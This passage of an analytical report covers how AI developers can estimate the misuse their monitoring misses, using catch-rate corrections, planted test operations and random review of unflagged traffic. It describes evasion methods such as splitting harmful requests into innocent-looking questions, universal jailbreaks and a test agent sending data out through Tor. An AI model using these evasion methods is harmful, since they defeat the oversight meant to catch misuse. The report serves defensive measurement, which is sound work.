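A bird flu researcher in the same report tried to stay anonymous by using a private email service and a rented server in the US. Anthropic still discovered the work, after the researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic does not say how it found the work, but someone who asked only three questions would have been much harder to find.

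Many other periods in the report don't show how long an operation ran. For example, Anthropic counted 4,700 invented personas on the Chinese studio's dating apps over two weeks in April 2026, but those two weeks are only the period it examined.

A constant daily chance is a simplification, because the chance may rise as an account builds up a history for investigators to analyse and fall when the actor switches to a new account. Still, the model is enough to show that patient operations can be common among caught cases even when they are hard to spot.

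We can't calculate the number of missed cases from the durations of caught ones. Harrington and Wei show why in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (2017). They studied cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. In their model, a cartel can end in any year, either because it collapses by itself or because the authorities discover it.

If every cartel faces the same chances, discovered cartels last exactly as long on average as all cartels do, even though discovery cuts cartels short. The authorities discover the same fraction of cartels at every age, so the discovered ones are a fair sample.

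Discovered cartels give a biased estimate of average duration when the chances of collapse or discovery differ between cartels. If some cartels are more prone to collapse, many of them disappear before anyone finds them, so the discovered ones last longer than average. If some are easier to discover, they tend to be short-lived and are over-represented in the sample, which makes the estimate too low. In most of Harrington and Wei's simulations, the error in average duration was below 20%. When the two chances were independent of each other, it was at most 34%.

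Durations are much less informative about how many cartels escape discovery, because they show how often cartels end but not how many ended because they were discovered. Harrington and Wei conclude that the undiscovered share could be anything from almost none to almost all.

The durations of caught AI misuse operations don't show what share of all operations the developer catches. Suppose these durations imply that 10% of running operations end each day. If the developer catches 9% a day and another 1% stop by themselves, it eventually catches about 90% of all operations. If it catches only 1% a day and another 9% stop by themselves, it eventually catches about 10%. The caught operations would have the same durations in both cases.

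### Correcting for unequal catch rates

A developer that knows its catch rates can correct for them. It counts each caught case as 1/c operations, where c is the catch rate for that kind of operation:

estimated number of operations = the sum of 1/c over all caught cases

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who proposed it in 1952. In the thousand-operation example, each of the 450 poorly concealed cases counts as two operations and each of the 5 well-concealed cases counts as twenty. This gives 900 poorly concealed operations and 100 well-concealed ones, which are the correct totals.

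Survey researchers often use this method because they set each person's chance of being picked. An AI developer has to estimate its catch rates, for instance by planting test misuse. If the true catch rate for well-concealed operations were 2% but the developer believed it was 5%, it would estimate 100 such operations instead of 250.

Chance also matters more when catch rates are low. With 100 well-concealed operations and a catch rate of 5%, the developer will usually catch between 1 and 9, so its estimate could range from 20 to 180. With a catch rate of 1%, it has a 37% chance of catching none. The estimate would then be zero, and a single caught case would change it to 100.

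The method can't account for kinds of operation that the developer has no chance of catching. If the example included another 300 operations with a catch rate of zero, the estimate would stay at 1,000 when the true total was 1,300. No caught case would represent those 300, so there would be nothing to give extra weight to.

Two of Anthropic's biological cases suggest how such a gap could arise. Both involved researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and their stated purposes were mostly or entirely medical. The biological safety classifier mostly did not intervene, because it is designed to keep known weapons of mass harm out of novices' reach. Anthropic banned the accounts because the researchers were using Claude from countries it does not serve. Scientists doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule, and their catch rate might have been close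 to zero. It is also unclear whether such work counts as misuse, so a developer would first have to decide whether to include it in the total.

### Correcting for false positives

The weighting method treats every caught case as real misuse. That is reasonable for cases investigators have confirmed, but raw alerts and automatic bans include mistakes. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct for such mistakes in medical testing.

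As in the formula for precision, p is prevalence, and r and f are the shares of misuse and of legitimate use that a detector flags. The flagged share of all traffic is then r × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

If there are no false positives, f is zero and the formula becomes the flagged share divided by r. This is the same correction as counting each caught case as 1/r cases.

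*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to rapid HIV tests of pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 tests, 12 (5.3%) were positive. Earlier research had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave false positives for 3.1% of uninfected people. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%.

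The standard error of that estimate was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. It was this large mainly because the earlier research had included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive, which is very little evidence about the false-positive rate.

AI misuse is probably rarer still, which makes the correction even more sensitive to error. In a test by Abbasi and colleagues, a detector of hijacked AI agents flagged 77% of hijacked sessions and 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would flag 20.16% of all sessions, and the formula would correctly give a prevalence of 2%. But if the developer believed the false-positive rate was 18%, it would estimate a prevalence of 3.7%. At 20% the estimate would be 0.3%, and at 21% it would be negative.

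A developer that gets a negative result at least knows that some input is wrong. Edwards and colleagues also stress that r and f must apply to the population under study. A developer's error rates from a set of test prompts may not hold for real users, and they may change over time. *From case counts to probability sampling* (2026), a simulation of pandemic surveillance, applies the correction to weekly test results and describes it as unbiased only if the test's accuracy stays constant. A developer that keeps improving its detectors would have to measure r and f again after each change, or the improvements would look like a trend in misuse.

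The correction can also fail completely. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) found this with an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The paper compared the problems that a second model, acting as an automated judge, caught in the agent's conversations with those that people found by reading the transcripts. These were faults in customer service, not misuse, but the statistical problem is the same.

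The automated system caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch, and about 18% when the batches were pooled. In another batch, of 100 conversations, it raised no alarms, although human review confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is zero, the numerator is −f, so the estimated prevalence is zero or negative, and no correction can recover the defects from the alarms.

If the system had raised some alarms, the correction would have been large. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with a similar detection rate, a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. They offer this only as a rough illustration. They had not measured false positives, and their detection rate was for recurring problems, but the formula requires the rate for individual turns of conversation. Their test conversations also contained more difficult orders than real traffic would, which probably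 exaggerated the undercount.

The alarm stayed silent because it was connected only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but none of those notes could set it off. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a classifier, finding that it flags most misuse, and using that figure as the catch rate. If many of the alerts never reach an investigator, the true catch rate is much lower. The corrections for caught cases need the catch rate of the whole process, up to the point where someone confirms the case.

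### Estimating the harm from missed operations

Even a perfect count of missed operations would not show how much harm they do, because a few operations can cause most of the damage. Suppose each poorly concealed operation in the thousand-operation example did $10,000 of harm and each well-concealed one did $1 million. The 455 caught operations then did $9.5 million of harm, and the 545 missed ones did $99.5 million. The developer caught 46% of the operations, but those accounted for only 9% of the harm. If it estimated total harm by dividing the harm from caught operations by its catch rate, it would get $21 million, when the true total was $109 million.

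Davies and Ormosi (2014), in *The economic impact of cartels and anti-cartel enforcement*, tried to estimate this kind of hidden harm for cartels. Of 1,504 estimates of cartel overcharges, 359 came from times and places where cartels were legal and had no need to hide, an advantage that nobody studying AI misuse has. The legal cartels gave a rough picture of what the whole population might look like without enforcement. The 35% of cases with the highest overcharges accounted for 78% of the harm.

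Davies and Ormosi then ran 10,000 simulations for each of several assumptions about which cartels the authorities detect. They varied the overall detection rate between 10% and 33%, the range earlier studies had found. When they assumed that more harmful cartels are more likely to be detected, which they thought most plausible, undetected harm averaged about 3.1 times detected harm and was between 2.2 and 4.9 times in 90% of the simulations. When they assumed that more harmful cartels are less likely to be detected, the average was 5.2 times.

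A simple multiplier does fairly well here. A detection rate of 21.5% implies undetected harm of 3.65 times detected harm, which is well within the range. The multiplier works partly because detection rates in the simulations never differed by much more than threefold. It failed badly in the invented AI example because catch rates differed tenfold and harm per operation differed a hundredfold. Without evidence about both differences, there is no good reason to use the cartel multiplier for AI misuse.

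Even for cartels, 3.1 may be too low. Harrington and Wei argue that some well-known estimates that economists treat as detection rates actually measure how often cartels end for any reason. The true detection rate could therefore be lower, and undetected harm higher.

Davies and Ormosi also show why the amount of harm detected is a poor measure of success. In their simulations, a weak authority detected 17% of all the harm that cartels could have done, while a strong one detected only 3.5%. The strong authority was better at detection, but it had deterred so many cartels that there was less harm to find. An AI developer whose safeguards drive attackers away could report less harm than a competitor with weaker safeguards.

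AI misuse adds a complication because developers often stop operations before they do much damage. Anthropic says it can see influence operations while people are still building them, and that it stopped several before they found an audience. One company's platform for profiling social media users in the Persian Gulf region was still at the pilot stage when Anthropic caught it. Cases like these did little harm partly because Anthropic caught them. A similar operation that it missed would have carried on, so missed cases can do more harm on average than caught ones, even if both groups started out equally dangerous.

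## Planting test misuse to measure the catch rate

A developer needs to know its catch rates to correct for the misuse its caught cases leave out, and it can't work those rates out from the cases alone. But it can invent misuse operations, run them on its own service among the real ones and count how many its staff catch. This planted misuse is called *seeded traffic*, and each planted operation is a *seed*. Because the developer knows how many seeds it planted, the share caught measures the catch rate directly, provided the seeds are as hard to catch as the real operations they represent.

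### Planted bugs and planted bombs

Software engineers had the idea first. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed adding known errors to a program before testers examined it. If the testers find s of the S planted errors, along with n real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

N = n × S / s

Suppose an engineer plants 50 errors, and the testers find 40 of them along with 24 real ones. They have found 80% of the planted errors, so the 24 real errors are probably about 80% of the real total. That total would be about 30, with about six still to be found. This is the same calculation as counting each caught case as 1/c operations, with s/S (here 40/50) as the catch rate c.

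The formula fails if planted errors are easier or harder to find than real ones. James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche compared the two in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005). Errors that a program generated by making small changes to code were about as hard to detect as real errors, but errors that people planted by hand seemed to be harder. People can evidently make planted errors too hard to find, but with AI misuse the more common worry is that the planted cases will be too easy to catch.

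Airports use the same method on baggage screeners. In *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener raises an alarm or fails to, the machine shows that the object was a test. Airports mostly keep their detection rates secret, but researchers have published some findings from the data. Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger (2005) concluded that an individual screener's score becomes reliable only with a large, varied library of images and several months of results. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) used test-image data from an international airport and found that heavy workloads and longer shifts hurt detection. An AI developer should expect similar effects on its investigators, so it needs to plant test cases in busy weeks as well as quiet ones.

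Test images measure only whether a person recognizes an object on a screen. A test of the whole checkpoint can produce a very different result. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of the failures involved searches of people, which test images can't assess. Similarly, a developer that tests only its classifiers will miss failures in the other parts of its detection process.

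### How to run the test

The developer first decides which kinds of actor to study. It should vary concealment separately from technical skill. A small test might cover careless and careful fraudsters, and careless and careful hackers.

The testers then write whole operations for each kind of misuse, rather than single prompts, because much misuse consists of requests that look harmless individually.

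Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured the effect of splitting up a harmful request. They wrote 50 hard biology questions that well-protected models usually refuse, then had a weaker model break each one into smaller questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the smaller ones. The smaller questions were also harder to detect than *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A test made only of openly harmful prompts would therefore not measure how well a developer catches people who split up their requests.

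The seeds must also break the developer's rules. Brown and colleagues report that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a leading misuse dataset, mostly because the questions were only loosely related to harmful work. If a seed consists of permitted requests with no harmful purpose connecting them, a reviewer who lets it pass hasn't made a mistake.

The testers run each operation from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts, because monitoring may treat company test accounts differently. They spread the start dates over several months. A few people outside the detection team keep the list of planted operations, and reviewers treat every case as real. Someone with access to the list must be ready to step in before a reviewer reports a planted case to the police.

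For each seed, the testers record whether the software flagged it, whether anyone investigated, whether the investigator confirmed misuse, whether the developer banned the accounts, and when each of these things happened. They should also note whether the ban covered all of the operation's accounts. In this invented example, the developer plants 100 seeds of each kind:

| Stage reached | Poorly concealed seeds | Well-concealed seeds |
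|---|---|---|
| Planted | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by software | 80 | 30 |
| Investigated | 60 | 9 |
| Confirmed as misuse | 50 | 5 |
| All accounts banned | 40 | 2 |

The final catch rates are 50% and 5%, as in the example of a thousand operations, so well-concealed operations are ten times as hard to catch. If the developer had tested only the software, it would have found rates of 80% and 30%, less than a threefold difference. The gap widens at the review stage because reviewers pass over the weaker alerts and struggle to confirm the ones they do examine. The developer can also use the table to decide where to spend money. For example, a better classifier would help less than expected if investigators had no time for the extra alerts.

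The dates matter because a 30-day seed doesn't directly measure the chance of catching a 90-day operation. Suppose each well-concealed seed ran for 30 days unless caught, and the five catches came after 15 days on average. The seeds then ran for 2,925 days in total, and five catches in 2,925 days is a daily chance of about 0.17%. If that chance stayed constant, a 90-day operation would have about a 14% chance of being caught.

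### How much a few catches can tell

The 5% catch rate for well-concealed operations rests on only five catches, so it could differ substantially from the true rate by chance. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, would include the true value at least 95% of the time. For 5 catches out of 100, the standard exact method gives a range of about 1.6% to 11.3%. A developer would have a 2.5% chance of catching five or more seeds if the true catch rate were 1.6%, and the same chance of catching five or fewer if it were 11.3%.

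If the developer also caught five real operations of this kind, the best estimate is that 100 existed. Dividing five by each end of the interval gives a range of roughly 44 to 305.

That range is still too narrow because the number of real catches also depends partly on luck. We can account for both sources of chance by looking at all ten catches together. If N real operations and 100 seeds are equally hard to catch, each catch has an N / (N + 100) chance of being a real operation. Five of the ten were real, which is compatible with a chance from about 19% to 81%. Solving for N gives roughly 23 to 435 real operations.

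More seeds would help only up to a point. With 1,000 seeds and 50 catches, the interval for the catch rate shrinks to about 3.7% to 6.5%. But even if the developer knew the rate was exactly 5%, five real catches would still be compatible with anything from about 32 to 233 operations. To narrow that range much, the developer would have to combine several years of cases, and actors and detectors would both change over that time.

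Common, poorly concealed operations are much easier to count. If the developer catches 50 of 100 seeds, the interval for the catch rate is about 40% to 60%, and 450 caught real cases imply between 748 and 1,130 operations, ignoring chance variation in the 450. A sensible developer would therefore plant more of the well-concealed seeds, because it learns more from each extra one.

The ratio between the two catch rates determines how far the mix of caught cases is distorted, and it is uncertain too. The best estimate is ten, but a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 24. Even a ratio of 4 would mean that careful actors are badly under-represented among the caught cases, although their number would remain uncertain.

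If the developer plants 60 seeds and catches none, it can be 95% confident that the catch rate is below about 5%, since a higher rate would usually have produced at least one catch. But the rate could also be 0.1% or zero, so the developer can't put an upper limit on the number of missed operations, no matter how many seeds it plants and misses. If it has caught real operations that were supposedly of the same kind, it can still conclude that there were probably many more of them, or that its seeds were harder to catch than the real operations.

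All these intervals assume that the seeds are independent. They won't be if ten testers each write ten seeds and repeat their own habits. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of seeds per tester and ρ is how strongly the results of one tester's seeds resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With ten seeds per tester and a ρ of 0.2, 100 seeds provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Twenty testers writing five seeds each would provide more.

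### What developers and the UK government have tested

No developer appears to have published a catch rate from test operations planted in live traffic. The figures developers publish from live traffic are counts, such as the number of accounts banned. Their detection percentages come mainly from *fixed test sets*, which are collections of examples they run through a detector outside their normal service.

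Like Gemini's, GPT-5.6's monitoring has a fast first check and a slower second one. The safety document that OpenAI published with the GPT-5.6 models in 2026 reports that the full system flagged 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples in a fixed test set. OpenAI built the set from borderline or high-risk cases in real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and artificial examples, so the percentages don't describe live traffic.

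Using investigators' cases is a reasonable way to check that the system still recognizes known threats. It also introduces selection bias, because somebody had already found those conversations. However, OpenAI deliberately made the set difficult, so the system may do better on blatant misuse.

A reader also can't turn 80.6% into a catch rate for operations. If each openly harmful conversation had an independent 80.6% chance of being flagged, an operation with three of them would have a 99% chance of at least one flag, while an operation made entirely of innocent-looking requests might have almost no chance. A flag is also only the first step. OpenAI says that accounts above certain risk thresholds "may be escalated" for closer automated review and sometimes for review by a person, but gives no figures for how often this leads to a confirmed case or a ban.

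OpenAI gives another figure, 93.5%, for key prompts written by *red-teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They were attempting six tasks that stood in for work on new biological threats. This test is closer to seeding because the prompts were part of larger tasks, but the figure still scores prompts rather than whole tasks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses the risk of malicious hacking "at the operation and campaign level" and warns that a user can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. Yet its published test of misuse monitoring still uses the same mixture of examples as before, rather than whole operations.

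OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The tests covered everything from single answers to the complete product, and led to more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Testing the complete product revealed faulty settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Giving a classifier a list of prompts would not have revealed these faults.

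However, OpenAI had switched off account bans so that the testers could keep working. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works on many different harmful requests, and it set off many moderation flags while searching. OpenAI infers that monitoring would probably flag a real attacker who tried this and eventually lead to a ban. That seems reasonable, but the exercise couldn't measure how many attackers OpenAI would ban or how soon, because the bans were off. The inference also wouldn't cover someone who got a finished jailbreak from someone else and so never set off the flags that came from searching for one.

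AISI often measures safeguards by the effort needed to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first system to answer a range of requests about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to do the same with the second. This is good evidence that the second system's safeguards were stronger, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed the expert during those 7 hours.

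Testing a complete set of safeguards at once is hard to organize. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests testing the parts separately and combining the results into an estimate of how much they slow attackers down. This is practical, but each part has to be tested against the same kind of actor. In the invented table, software flagged 30% of the well-concealed seeds. Suppose the developer didn't know how often its reviewers confirmed well-concealed seeds after they were flagged, and instead used the rate for poorly concealed ones, where reviewers confirmed 50 of the 80 flagged. Combining the two rates would give a catch rate of 19% for well-concealed operations, nearly four times the true 5%.

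In July 2026, AISI described an exercise with a design closer to seeding, although it concerned AISI's own computer security. AI agents probed a copy of its cloud systems while the usual detection tools ran. A basic commercial alerting tool flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced tool detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take over credentials. The results don't measure AI developers' catch rates, but they show how planted activity can reveal that a detector is missing attacks, when its lack of alerts could otherwise suggest there were none.

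Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 provide indirect evidence of how often its classifiers catch openly harmful requests. When the classifiers detect hacking, an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic found that Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, which suggests that the classifiers intercepted most of the relevant work. But those tests are undisguised measures of hacking ability, so at best they resemble poorly concealed test misuse.

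A developer can also replay a real incident. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI checked its safeguards against an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It concluded that the safeguards used in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Replaying a real case avoids unrealistic seeds, but one case is too few to estimate a rate well. Even if OpenAI's conclusion is right, one success in one attempt gives a 95% interval of 2.5% to 100%.

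### Testers can plant only what they can imagine

Seeds will tend to resemble cases the testers already know about, and those are mostly cases that somebody caught. The best-hidden actors may do things no tester has thought of, so the measured catch rate is probably too high for them, and the estimated number of missed operations too low.

Suppose there are 100 well-concealed operations a year. The developer catches 5% of the 60 that resemble the seeds and 0.5% of the 40 that hide better, for an average of 3.2 catches a year. Dividing 3.2 by the measured 5% catch rate gives an estimate of 64 operations instead of 100. Better statistics would make the developer more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

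Outside testers reduce this problem because they don't share all of the developer's assumptions. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and cut the success rate of the best one it found from 10% to zero. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. Getting forbidden help from a model is different from keeping an operation hidden for months, but developers who didn't foresee every jailbreak probably won't foresee every kind of concealment either.

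AISI's testers had advantages that criminals lack, such as seeing the monitoring model's reasoning. Planted test cases written with that knowledge could be harder to catch than most real operations. A developer could therefore compare the catch rates for testers who know how the monitoring works and testers who don't.

The developer could also give testers different amounts of time to prepare. Suppose the catch rate is 60% after an hour's preparation, 25% after a day's, 8% after a week's and 3% after a month's. The rate is still falling, so there is no reason to think that 3% applies to an intelligence agency with a year to spare. If the rate had instead levelled off at 25% after a day, the developer would have some grounds for applying it to more patient actors. The comparison wouldn't rule out a method of hiding that no tester had considered, but it would show whether taking more care in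 ordinary ways makes much difference.

Some seeds can copy operations that outsiders discovered first. One candidate is the Russian propaganda effort run through a radio station in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic learned of from All Eyes on Wagner. Such cases show what can get past a developer's monitoring, at least for a while. But there are few of them, and developers usually improve their detectors after each one, so a seed that copies an old case tests whether the improvement worked. To learn more, the developer should change the details and hide the new version from the people who build the detectors.

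Developers can check whether planted cases are realistic by comparing the ones they catch with the real operations they catch. If the planted cases lasted three days on average and the real ones lasted three weeks, the planted cases aren't realistic enough. A stricter check is to give experienced investigators a mixture of both and ask which are fake. If the planted cases are realistic, the investigators should do no better than chance.

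Passing that check is hard. In 2026, Microsoft reported on using AI to write records of computer attacks for developing detectors. Its best method had several AI agents write, criticize and revise the records. The results usually had the right events in the right order, but differed noticeably from real records in details such as file locations and exact commands, which limited their value for testing detectors. Running real attacks in a laboratory gives more accurate records but takes much longer. Planted AI misuse has the advantage that the model's replies are real, but the tester still has to imitate the user, and may write tidier requests than a real criminal would.

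This comparison can use only real operations that the developer caught. The seeds could match those operations perfectly and still differ from the ones that monitoring misses, so I would not treat any of these remedies as a full answer.

 

The catch rate that planted tests give for careful actors is probably an upper limit, so the number of operations estimated from it is probably a lower limit. Random review of real traffic depends less on the testers' imagination, because reviewers start from what users did.

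For some kinds of misuse, planted tests instead underestimate the catch rate. A planted scam has no victims to complain about it, and a planted propaganda campaign has no readers who might tip off a journalist, so these tests measure only detection without outside help. If victims' complaints lead the developer to many real scams, its true catch rate for scams is higher than its rate for planted ones.

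### What seeding costs

A realistic planted test may require the model to produce something harmful, such as working malware. Testers can keep the output on isolated machines, attack only computers they own, and stop a test propaganda operation before it posts anything. They can also leave out the most dangerous biological work, but then they won't know the catch rate where a miss would matter most.

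Isolation can fail, especially when AI agents carry out the test misuse. On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI was testing what agents could do with open internet access and the developers' hacking classifiers switched off. AISI staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. In a seeding test, the classifiers would normally stay on, but the staff running it would need to react just as fast while keeping the test secret from reviewers.

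Good seeds also take a lot of work to write. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept only 50 on biology, plus some on cybersecurity, after removing those that were too easy or too harmless, or that lacked an agreed answer. A seed that imitates a month-long operation, rather than a single question, needs a believable purpose, a history and someone to respond to whatever the model does.

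Caught seeds will contaminate the developer's records unless someone removes them. In the invented example, the developer catches 55 of its 200 seeds, which would inflate its annual count of 455 real cases by 12%. Seeds could also end up in the data used to train classifiers, which would then become better at detecting seeds than real misuse. The people who hold the list of seeds need to remove them before the developer trains a detector, publishes a count or shares its findings with other companies.

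Seeds also take up reviewers' time, and they change what reviewers expect to see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed bags missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If planted operations made misuse much more common in the review queue, reviewers might become more alert, and the measured catch rate would be too high for the months without seeds. A developer can largely avoid this by planting a few seeds all year.

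Reviewers may also learn to recognize the tests. Airport screeners find out at once whether an image was fake, which helps train them but also teaches them what fakes look like. An AI developer can wait until a round of testing ends before telling its reviewers which cases were planted, and then retire those seeds. If old seeds become easier to catch while new ones of the same difficulty do not, reviewers may have learned to recognize the old ones.

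## Re-examining traffic that raised no alarm

A developer can also check the real traffic that its monitoring let through to see how much of it was misuse. It can have people read a random sample or search all the stored traffic again with a better detector.

### Reading a random sample

Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a year that raise no alarm, and 1,000 of them, or one in 100,000, are misuse. Reviewers who read a random million would find about ten cases of misuse. At two minutes per conversation, the reading would take 33,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work for one person. If the reviewers found ten cases, the 95% interval for the total number among the 100 million would still be roughly 480 to 1,840.

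A smaller sample will probably contain no misuse, but finding none only puts an upper limit on how common misuse is. If a share p of conversations is misuse, the chance of finding none in n random reviews is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest prevalence still reasonably compatible with finding none. After 10,000 reviews without a find, the limit would be 0.03%, or 30,000 of the 100 million conversations, which is thirty times the true number.

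Reviewers can find more missed misuse by concentrating on conversations that came close to raising an alarm. In this invented example, the 1% of unflagged conversations with the highest detector scores contain 600 of the 1,000 missed cases, and reviewers read 50,000 conversations from that 1% and another 50,000 from the rest.

| | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged conversations | 1 million | 99 million |
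| Cases of misuse among them | 600 | 400 |
| Conversations reviewed | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Cases found, on average | 30 | 0.2 |
| Cases that each find represents | 20 | 1,980 |

This is called *stratified sampling*. The estimate stays unbiased because each case found counts for more where a smaller share of conversations was sampled. A simple random sample of 100,000 conversations would yield one case on average, whereas this one yields 30. Those 30 cases give a decent estimate for the higher-scoring group, with an interval of about 400 to 860 cases.

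Misuse in the lower-scoring group is still hard to estimate. Reviewers would most likely find no cases there, which is compatible with anything up to about 5,900 cases, and finding a single case would add 1,980 to the estimate. Stratified sampling therefore helps most with misuse that the detector scored fairly high, but not high enough to raise an alarm. Well-concealed operations will tend to score low, so it helps less with them.

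The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar problem when it chooses tax returns for research audits. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US government's audit office, GAO, the IRS now uses AI to draw two samples. One targets returns where an audit is likely to change the tax bill a lot. The other covers all returns but groups them by how much auditors might learn from them about new or rarely seen kinds of error. An AI developer could borrow the second idea by giving extra reviews to conversations unlike those it has examined before, whatever their scores.

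### How social media companies measure what they miss

Social media companies have sampled this way for years. Of the hate speech Facebook removed, the share its systems found before anyone reported it had risen from 23.6% to more than 97%. Facebook (2021) explained that it still needed sampling because this share covers only the posts it removed and doesn't measure how many it missed.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, therefore estimates the share of all views that went to content that breaks its rules. Staff label a random sample of views, drawn more heavily from areas where violations are more likely. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles disagreements. For very rare violations, the company publishes only an upper limit, for the same reason that 10,000 clean reviews can't show that misuse is absent.

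YouTube publishes a similar figure. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) is a statistician's assessment of the method, commissioned by Google. YouTube sorts videos into four groups by a classifier's score and puts videos without a score in a fifth, and people check thousands of sampled views a day. The company adjusts each group's sample size daily, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. In the first quarter of 2021, it estimated that 0.18% of views were of violating videos, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett judged the sampling sound but did not assess the quality of the human reviews.

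That precision depends on violations being fairly common. If YouTube checked 4,000 views a day, the figure Barnett used in his calculations, it would check about 364,000 a quarter. A simple random sample of that size would contain around 650 violations if 0.18% of views were violations, but fewer than four if one in 100,000 were.

Having a model do the reading makes much larger samples affordable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing site Pinterest that labels over a million items a day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. It selects items using their view counts and a classifier's risk score. Compared with sampling by views alone, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. In a simulation, favouring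 risky items much more strongly made the interval almost three times as wide, because the estimate then depended heavily on a few violations from thinly sampled groups, like the single find that represents 1,980 cases in the table.

A model can label conversations cheaply, but false positives remain a problem. If one conversation in 100,000 involved misuse and the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, a million conversations would include about ten real cases and produce about 1,000 false positives. An AI developer could still have people check the thousand or so conversations that the model flagged. People would also need to read some of the conversations that the model passed to learn what it had missed.

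Changing the reviewers can also change the estimated rate of misuse, even when actual misuse stays the same. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures. It could have checked this explanation by having the retrained reviewers relabel the previous quarter's sample. An AI developer that replaces its reviewing model should likewise have the new model relabel an earlier sample.

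### Sampling accounts to find whole operations

The social media figures are shares of views, but judging what caught cases leave out requires a count of operations. Reading conversations one at a time would also miss schemes such as the Chinese studio's fake dating profiles, where no single exchange revealed the deception. A developer can address both problems by choosing accounts at random and reviewing all of each account's activity.

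Suppose the thousand operations in the example took place on a service with a million accounts, and each used one account. Monitoring missed 545 of them. If reviewers recognized every case, a review of 20,000 random accounts would find about 11 of the missed operations, perhaps two of them well concealed. Each operation found would represent 50 missed ones. Sampling accounts takes far fewer reviews than sampling conversations, although each review takes longer.

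Reviewers would also have to correct for operations with many accounts. The Alibaba-affiliated operation had more than 3,500, so it would have been over 3,500 times as likely to turn up in such a sample as a lone fraudster with one account. To correct for this, reviewers would count each of its sampled accounts as about 1/3,500 of an operation, which they could do only if they knew how many accounts it had. If they found only half of the accounts, they would give each one twice the weight it should have, and one operation would be counted as two.

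### Reviewers miss cases too

A random sample gives a good estimate of misuse only if the people who examine it can recognize misuse. Tax authorities have studied this problem for decades, because they use random audits to estimate tax evasion and know that auditors miss some of it.

The IRS made an early measurement of how much its auditors missed, by accident. In a 1976 study, auditors worked without the forms that employers, banks and others file about people's income. The IRS later compared the audits with those forms and found that for every $1.00 of such income the auditors had detected, they had missed another $2.28. The agency therefore began multiplying some kinds of detected income by up to 3.28. A multiplier of 3.28 means that auditors caught about 30% of the income.

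Such a second source of information often doesn't exist. The alternative is *detection-controlled estimation*, which uses differences in how much examiners find. Suppose two reviewers at an AI company each receive 10,000 random accounts, and one confirms 40 cases of misuse while the other confirms 20. Their accounts should contain about the same amount of misuse, so the second reviewer probably misses at least half of it. The true prevalence is 0.4% if the first reviewer finds everything and 0.8% if she finds only half.

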